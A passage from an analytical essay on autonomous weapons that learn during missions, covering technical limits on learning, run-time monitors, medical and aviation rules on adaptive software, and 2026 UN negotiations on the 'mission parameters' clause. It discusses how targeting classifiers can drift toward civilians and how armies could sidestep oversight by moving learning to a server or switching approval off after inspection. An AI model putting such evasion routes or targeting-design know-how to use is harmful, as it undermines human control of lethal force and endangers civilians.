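and its final score could not exceed 46%, whatever the classifier learned. Now imagine a classifier of the same kind with a million weights, each of which can move by only 0.001. If every feature has a value of 0.5, the raw score can change by 500, so this apparently strict cap guarantees nothing. Large networks are not simple sums, but they have the same problem, because many tiny changes can add up to a large one.

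It may therefore make more sense to limit changes in the model's behaviour than changes in its weights. The software could reject any update that changes the model's decisions on a protected set of images, such as pictures of ambulances, buses and tractors, although this protects only what the set contains. Developers can also pull the model back towards a fixed reference while it learns, as Sacilotti and colleagues did with their video classifier.

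Engineers could limit target types by removing a weapon's ability to create new classes of target. The US Navy's carrier-deck prototype groups unfamiliar images and can create new classes from them, and Goodman and colleagues gave it adjustable settings for how quickly it does so. Without this ability, a weapon could still learn to recognise a radar under netting, but it could not add a new kind of object to its targets. It might still start classifying tractors as radars. Engineers could also limit learning by area, for example by making a drone delete what it learned about netting in one valley before it enters the next, where the same netting may cover market stalls.

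### Enforcing the limits

Suppose a drone may adapt its classifier up to a cap, and may use the new version only after tests. Engineers would first put the approved model, the target list, the mission parameters, the cap and the tests in memory that the learning software cannot write to. They would also have to lock thresholds and any stored notes that affect targeting. If the learning software enforced its own cap, a single fault could disable both the software and the cap. Before the drone arms itself, a separate program would calculate a fingerprint of each locked part and compare it with the approved fingerprint.

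Learning would take place in a candidate version, which receives the same images as the approved version but controls nothing. Software records where the two disagree. If they disagree about 12 of 400 vehicles, analysts can review 12 images instead of 400. Agreement is less informative, because the candidate started as a copy of the approved version and probably shares many of its mistakes. A candidate that learns by trial and error also gets no feedback on choices that differ from the approved version's, because the weapon never carries them out.

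The candidate then has to pass tests that engineers chose beforehand, on images it has never trained on. Testing many candidates makes it likelier that a bad one will pass by luck. If an unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing, and the system produces 20 unsafe candidates whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Engineers can reduce this risk by testing fewer candidates, using more images or keeping a second set in reserve for the final decision.

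A person would then approve or reject the candidate, but cannot do so when jamming cuts the link. If the drone has to wait for approval, it stays on the old version during jamming, when the military argument for learning on board is strongest. Letting the software promote the candidate itself after a delay would make human approval optional. For a weapon, the safer default is to stay on the approved version.

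In the Navy prototype, new weights that pass the tests replace the reserve set only if the current weights no longer meet the required standard, or if the current weights perform worse than the new ones and the designers have turned on a setting to maximise performance. With that setting off, the system keeps weights that still meet the standard, which seems sensible because adapting an already accurate model can make it worse.

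After promotion, a run-time monitor would check whether the new version still behaves acceptably and whether the surroundings resemble those in its tests. One kind of monitor uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction is worse for images unlike those the network was trained on, so a large error suggests that the classifier wasn't trained on such images either. Such a monitor needs careful tuning. If it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images, and the camera supplies ten a second, it will raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. Requiring several flags in a row reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if the images were independent, because successive images usually show the same object.

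When the monitor raises a justified alarm, the drone can return to the last approved version, which it carries in locked memory. It must also restore the old thresholds and notes. If it belongs to a group that shares updates, it must stop accepting them, or it may soon acquire the same fault again. Returning to an old version helps if the learning went wrong, but not if the surroundings have become unfamiliar, since the old version was not trained on them either. In that case the drone should stop attacking altogether, though neither response undoes a strike that has already happened.

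### What experiments have found

In 2023, Goodman and colleagues combined several of these mechanisms and tested them on small images of handwritten digits. A manager network weighted the answers of several classifiers by each one's estimated reliability. A monitor could notify users, start retraining or shut the system down.

The monitoring worked fairly well in this simple setting. Autoencoders trained on digits tilted within one range made larger errors on digits outside it, and the errors tended to grow with distance from that range. The system needed no labels to detect the change.

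The adaptation experiments started with digits tilted by up to 20 degrees, and the results were averaged over three runs. Retraining helped only when the tilt changed slowly, and its effect then depended on how fast new images replaced old ones in the training data. The classifiers stayed accurate well beyond their original range when replacement was fast, but when it was slow, the monitor eventually reported that the system no longer met its requirements, as it did for a system that didn't adapt. A cautious limit on how fast the training data could change would therefore have removed much of the benefit of learning. It is hard to say how slowly the tilt must change for retraining to help, because it moved by 10 degrees per step in the quick trials and by 5 to 20 degrees in the slow ones.

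The monitor in that experiment relied on confidence, which fell along with accuracy. In Amar and Lindenbaum's later tests, some classifiers stayed confident after they had collapsed, so the same monitor might have missed the failure. The Navy framework also includes a component that predicts the system's future performance and another that certifies how long it will remain within its requirements. These two components would be the most useful to lawyers, but the researchers left experiments on them for later.

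Newer work has tested separate parts of the problem on much harder images. In Lim and colleagues' 2026 experiments, partial resets nearly doubled one classifier's accuracy on the hardest streams, to 28%, which would still be useless in a weapon. A reset that responds to a general collapse would also probably miss a small change that affected only tractors.

### Civil rules on products that keep learning

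The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that are frozen at approval, so it does not cover systems that learn in operation. It also leaves out reinforcement learning and the most autonomous systems. Even for frozen models trained on labelled data, EASA initially planned to accept only applications that kept machine learning out of the two most safety-critical classes of component.

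The 2024 limits may not last, because EASA consulted on a new issue of its guidance until August 2026. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), a formal proposal published in 2025 covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. The website 120magl lists online learning among the systems that the proposal excludes.

Under the US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the maker of a medical device can seek approval for future changes along with the device itself. The application must include a plan that lists a limited number of specific changes, explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and states the results the updated model must achieve. The plan must also weigh the benefits and risks of the changes. If a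 later change follows the plan, the maker does not need to apply again.

The FDA will consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, and suggests that makers define "boundaries or guardrails" for them. Makers should also say how often updates will happen and whether every device will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital. Changes must stay within the device's intended use. The version of the guidance reissued in August 2025 still lets makers carry out the changes in a plan without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*), and it sets out when a change does need one. There was little practical experience of automatic learning to build on when the 2024 text appeared, and Healthcare Dive reported then that the AI devices on the market were all "locked".

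The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. If the provider specified a change in advance and the original assessment covered it, the change does not count as a substantial modification and needs no new assessment. Developers must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. EASA includes a related check for bias in slides on its own proposal. A weapon could easily develop such a feedback loop if it searched mainly where it had previously reported targets, because its mistakes would then determine what it saw next. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so these duties do not apply to the developer of such a weapon.

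Armies could adopt much of this. A weapon's approval could name the changes its software may make, the tests for each and the point at which learning must stop. The target profile is a fairly close equivalent of "intended use", so a plan could allow a weapon to recognise radars in worse light but not to start attacking lorries. The American device rules also guard against gradual drift. When a maker seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one that has a change plan, it must normally use the older device as it was before any changes under the plan. Reviewers of a weapon could likewise compare each version with the one they first approved.

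The evidence behind such a plan would be much weaker in war. A hospital can often check an AI's diagnosis against a biopsy or the patient's later health, while an army may never learn what its drone hit. The FDA wants test data that represent the patients who will use the device, and a maker can collect them. Representative data are harder to collect in war because enemies change their appearance to deceive sensors. A manufacturer can also normally reach its devices to correct or withdraw them, but an army cannot reach a drone whose link is jammed.

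A patient who accepts the risk of an imperfect medical device usually hopes to benefit from it, but a farmer whose tractor resembles a radar vehicle bears the risk of a weapon's learning and may gain nothing. An error rate that doctors would tolerate is therefore no guide to what an army should accept.

Enforcement would also be harder for weapons than for medical devices. If the maker of a medical device departs from the approved plan, the device generally becomes unlawful to sell, and the FDA can seek to have it seized. A state reviews its own weapons, often in secret, and the officials who would have to ground a drone for exceeding its plan serve the same government that wants to use it.

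## What states and institutions propose

Officials might observe limits on a weapon more firmly if their government had also promised other states to keep to them. Governments have discussed such promises since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Many states want a new protocol on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The law of war already applies to these weapons, so states disagree about whether they also need specific prohibitions and restrictions.

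A group of governmental experts, made up of national delegations, does most of the drafting. Its mandate from UNODA (2022), the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, requires it to "adopt its report by consensus", so one state can block a text that all the others accept. In December 2021 a majority wanted to open treaty negotiations, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for stopping them. The United States had instead proposed two years of work on a code of conduct, but the proposal received little support.

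Human Rights Watch argued that states could write a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. But the United States, Russia and China, which are among the countries most able to build weapons that learn, never joined those two treaties. The convention's consensus rule produces weaker texts, but these three countries have accepted them.

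### One clause through the drafts

From 2024 the experts worked on a "rolling text", which their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The description does not distinguish between rule-based systems, frozen models and systems that learn in operation.

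Learning appears in a single clause, under which states should ensure that mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including changes made "through real-time machine learning". This is one of five measures for keeping a weapon under human judgement and control. Another is ensuring that the people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

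The December text uses "should" for all five measures, but its prohibitions are unconditional. One of them bans using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law of war requires.

In January 2026, the chair discussed the text online with the convention's observers, who include campaign groups, international organisations and states that have not joined. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports some concern about the word "significantly". A few participants also pointed out that AI systems change continuously, and wanted every modification to lead to new training and technical support. Others complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was no longer in the text.

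The worry about "significantly" is reasonable, because the draft doesn't say how to measure significance and each state would use its own standard. But deleting the word would also forbid changes that nobody would want to forbid, such as a drone turning back early because its battery is low. It would be better to let the system narrow its parameters by itself and require human approval for any widening.

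On 2 September, two days before the deadline, Mexico welcomed the introduction of predictability, explainability and traceability, which had been missing from the draft, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript. The next day's draft still had predictability, reliability and traceability but not explainability. Chile and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots objected to the omission, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A researcher from Nottingham University wanted all four terms defined, with traceability meaning the ability to record, retain and reconstruct a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour.

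Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that none of the four terms remained in the text after the last night of the talks. The organisation says Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version also dropped references to ethical considerations and to design and development.

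For weapons that learn, dropping design and development from the rules may matter as much as dropping traceability. Engineers have to build limits on learning, such as a locked threshold or a separate candidate model, into the software before anyone uses the weapon. An officer in the field cannot add them. A rule that covers only use can forbid the officer to launch a weapon without such limits, but it doesn't oblige anyone to supply one that has them.

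### What the experts adopted

The experts adopted their report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026. The meeting ran through most of the night and, according to Human Rights Watch, ended in the early hours of 5 September. UNODA lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

A few hours before the adoption, Turkey put its reading of several paragraphs on record. It said paragraph 36D "does not preclude autonomous functions performed within mission parameters previously authorized by a ..." and gave self-protection and navigation as examples, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. This suggests that the December clause on mission parameters became paragraph 36D. It does not show whether the paragraph kept "significantly" or the reference to machine learning, so the December wording cannot be treated as the text states agreed.

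Turkey's reading is sensible for ordinary navigation, because nobody needs to approve each turn a drone makes inside an area an officer has already authorised. Self-protection is more troubling, because a weapon that fires to protect itself is selecting a target. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was acting in self-defence. If a weapon could learn during a mission what counts as a threat, prior permission to defend itself would cover attacks on things nobody had in mind when the permission was given.

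At the same meeting, the chair recorded how the group understood its description of LAWS. Whether a system fits the description depends on its capabilities, regardless of what its designers intended. A group of targets that people have picked out, such as a particular formation, differs from a category within which the system decides what to attack. A drone that an operator sends to find "tanks" therefore falls under the description even though a person chose the category.

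The following week, at a meeting to prepare for the convention's review conference, Austria said the result was "quite below our expectations". It complained that paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute to a text three years in the making. Austria did not name those delegations, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The chair said the report was nobody's preferred outcome and that consensus "necessarily requires accommodation".

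Under a paragraph that was later dropped, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that they could not use lawfully. The December version allowed them to keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures. Some observers had called this exception a loophole, and one had wanted the paragraph removed. But Germany, Cuba, New Zealand and others regretted that the whole paragraph was dropped, and Germany said it would raise the subject again in future negotiations. The chair also told the preparatory meeting that the measures against risk are still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. This requirement preserves part of the idea of predictability, but not the duty to reconstruct events afterwards.

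### The review conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

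Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS, says that most countries supported a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

The experts had also asked the conference to endorse the elements they agreed in September, and Russia was among the states that hoped it would. It is unclear whether it did, since neither Anews nor Yeni Şafak mentions an endorsement. If it did, a state that wants to weaken paragraph 36D would have to explain why it no longer accepts something it has approved twice. Without an endorsement, the state could more easily treat the paragraph as an earlier group's suggestion.

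Support for negotiations is much broader than this outcome implies. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour in September, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its membership. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for an instrument. The Assembly can decide by vote, so a few states cannot stop it from starting a treaty process of its own, though they can still stay out of the treaty.

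### Positions and reasons

The ICRC proposes the strictest rule on predictability. It wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts all others. The ban on unpredictable weapons would probably cover many weapons that learn in operation. It might not cover a system that can only adjust one tested threshold within fixed limits, because the user can still foresee the worst the system could do.

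In the September talks, the ICRC said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. It derives this from existing rules, under which users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. According to the transcript of that sitting, which the United Nations also produced automatically, the ICRC said that the measures on the list "cannot be diluted or framed as optional". Canada disagreed, saying that the measures are neither existing nor cumulative obligations and that states should choose among them according to the context.

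The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would exclude a farmhouse, which can become a military objective because soldiers are using it and may stop being one when they leave. The restriction would be particularly useful for weapons that learn. A system that had twice found soldiers in farmhouses might start to treat farmhouses as targets, and limits on where and how long it operates would not prevent that.

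China includes learning in its definition of LAWS. Its 2018 position paper lists five basic characteristics: lethality, full autonomy throughout the task, the impossibility of stopping the device once it has started, indiscriminate effects, and "evolution", meaning that the device learns by interacting with its surroundings and extends its capabilities beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five, the definition covers almost nothing that an army would want to buy. It would exclude, for example, a drone that learned to attack civilian targets but could still be switched off.

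China used these characteristics again in a 2022 paper, this time to distinguish "unacceptable" weapons, which it would prohibit, from acceptable ones that stay under human control. Human Rights Watch recorded in 2021 that China supported new law against using such weapons, but not against developing them. In September 2026, China welcomed the experts' report and said it supported continuing to develop rules within the convention.

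In 2022 a group of European governments that included France and Germany addressed learning by proposing that people should have to approve any substantial change to a weapon's mission parameters. The December clause closely resembles this proposal. A commander knows which parameters he entered before launch, so he can tell whether the weapon kept to them, and no one has to settle what counts as machine learning, but the rule protects only those parameters.

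The United States objects to the idea of "human control". At the experts' session in March 2026, it rejected the term and suggested "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations considered that too weak. Varella reports that delegations opposed to the concept of human control argue that it does not appear in the existing texts of the law of war. Pakistan replied that a safeguard should be judged by whether it can deal with the challenges of this century, not by whether its wording is old.

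Pakistan has the better argument about weapons that learn. The Geneva Conventions and their 1977 protocols don't mention software that changes after approval, because their drafters had never seen any. But the American alternative would hardly limit such a weapon, because an officer can show good faith and care based on everything he knows when he launches a drone, and the drone may later learn something he had no way of knowing.

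In September, the United States also questioned the draft's statement that the law of war applies "regardless of the technology used", saying that some rules, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons, do depend on the technology. Russia wanted to keep the phrase and asked for an explanation. The American point is correct, and it somewhat weakens the case against a new protocol, since the convention already has special rules for technologies that states considered especially dangerous.

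Russia holds that existing law fully covers weapons with artificial intelligence. At the preparatory meeting it saw no "convincing arguments" for additional preventive restrictions, and it claimed that LAWS can significantly reduce the harm that the law of war is meant to prevent. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide its form. The claim about reduced harm might be true of some frozen weapons, but nobody has published the comparison that would support it for weapons that learn in operation.

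Other governments object on practical grounds that they can't supervise a weapon at every moment. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds and a person has no time to intervene meaningfully. Israel said the phrase "human judgment and control" suggests continuing control over a weapon in operation. Israel and Britain both preferred the new word order, "control and human judgment". Israel pointed out that people can exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating parameters, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it.

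All of these take place before the weapon fires. They may be enough for a frozen model, because the version people judged is the one that attacks. If the weapon learns during the mission, the later version reflects their judgement only as far as they limited what it could learn. A government that relies on Israel's argument therefore has a particular reason to support a strict clause on changes during the mission, because continuous supervision matters less if nothing important can change.

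### Does the clause cover a drifting target profile?

The December text does not define "mission parameters". On a narrow reading, they are the entries a person makes before launch, such as "military lorries", one valley, two hours and at most three engagements. The invented heat-score weapon could stay within all of them and still attack the three civilian lorries, because its threshold could drift down while the entry "military lorries" stayed the same.

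On a broad reading, the parameter for target type means the objects that the weapon will actually accept, so the fall in the threshold changed it. A good argument for this reading is that real-time machine learning is much more likely to alter how a weapon recognises lorries than to rewrite an entry on a menu. It would be odd for the drafters to mention such learning and leave out its most obvious effect. However, the mention could also make sense on the narrow reading, because a learning route planner could conceivably extend a search area. Turkey's statement also fits the narrow reading better, because it emphasises parameters that a person has already authorised.

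| What changes during the mission | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| The drone extends its search area | Covered | Covered |
| A classifier starts to accept market stalls under netting as radars | Not covered | Covered |
| The attack threshold falls from 8 to 7.49 | Not covered | Covered, if the change is significant |
| An agent saves a note that vehicles under netting are radars | Not covered | Covered |
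| The drone learns to follow a busier road within its area | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| A classifier learns to reject more ambulances | Not covered | Covered, if the change is significant |

The December clause would also cover agents that adapt through stored notes, since it names machine learning only as an example. Whether a note needs a person's approval depends on what it changes. If an agent writes "search beyond the ridge as well", it has changed the area and needs approval on either reading. If it writes "vehicles under netting are radars", it has changed its target profile, and whether it needs approval depends on whether the profile is a mission parameter.

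Neither reading covers the case of the busier road. The drone stays in its area and its classifier doesn't change, but it makes more mistakes because it passes more civilian vehicles. The measure on anticipating and controlling effects would have to address this case, and a commander could comply if he considered the road beforehand.

The word "significantly" is also a problem because the clause doesn't set a baseline for measuring change. The threshold fell by 0.18, then 0.17, then 0.16. An army that assessed each update separately and counted only changes of 0.2 or more would find no significant change. Yet the threshold fell by a total of 0.51 from the version the lawyers approved, which is hard to call minor.

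It is also unclear what counts as "the system" when drones share what they learn. Suppose a computer at the base averages updates from twenty drones and sends the result back to all of them, with nobody checking it. A manufacturer might claim that the drones did not modify themselves, because the change came from outside. The December description of LAWS counts against this claim because it refers to a functionally integrated combination of "one or more weapons and technological components", which could well include the base computer. If it doesn't, an army could avoid the clause by moving the learning from the drone to a server.

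Finally, it is unclear what "human intervention" would have to involve. An officer who switches on the learning before take-off has intervened in some sense, and so has an operator who dismisses a notice he had no time to read. Advance approval is meaningful only if engineers have tested the full range of behaviour the weapon may learn, which is probably impossible for a large network.

Another provision in the December text comes closer to what is needed. Under it, states should review modifications that have "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The provision covers the right functions, but it is unclear whether it applies to changes that the software makes itself. The drafters could combine the two provisions so that a system could not widen what it attacks, by any technical means, until a person had approved a tested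 version. All changes would be measured from the last approved version. In principle, a system could still learn to spare ambulances without approval, but an army would have to test each update, because one that teaches the system to spare ambulances may also make it more likely to attack tractors.

Even on the narrow reading, the prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit would still apply to a weapon whose target profile drifted without bound. It would be much less useful against small drifts, where a commander can plausibly claim to have anticipated the effects well enough.

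### Who judges compliance

Under the December text, each state carries out its own legal reviews, investigates its own incidents through "effective internal mechanisms", and exchanges experience with others only if it wishes. The text sets up no inspectorate and does not require states to report. Turkey said in September that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology.

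This secrecy is understandable, because an enemy who obtained a drone's classifier could test camouflage against it. But without any access, other states cannot tell whether a weapon learns, because a drone that learns may have the same airframe, camera and chip as one that doesn't.

States could verify a few things without giving away the model. Before a conflict, an army could deposit the fingerprint of each approved version with a neutral body. If a drone later came down intact, investigators could compare its software's fingerprint with the deposited one. A match would show only that a frozen model had not changed. A learning model's fingerprint would differ after the first update, even if the change was harmless and within the rules. The army would then have to open its logs to investigators, if it had kept any. The final report no longer mentions traceability.

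Captured drones are a small and accidental sample, and an owner who expects to lose some will encrypt them. Regular peacetime inspections would reach more weapons but would show only the settings on the day of the inspection. If a weapon had an optional approval requirement like the one in the US Navy's carrier-deck prototype, an inspector could find the requirement switched on and certify the weapon as compliant, and the army could switch the requirement off afterwards.
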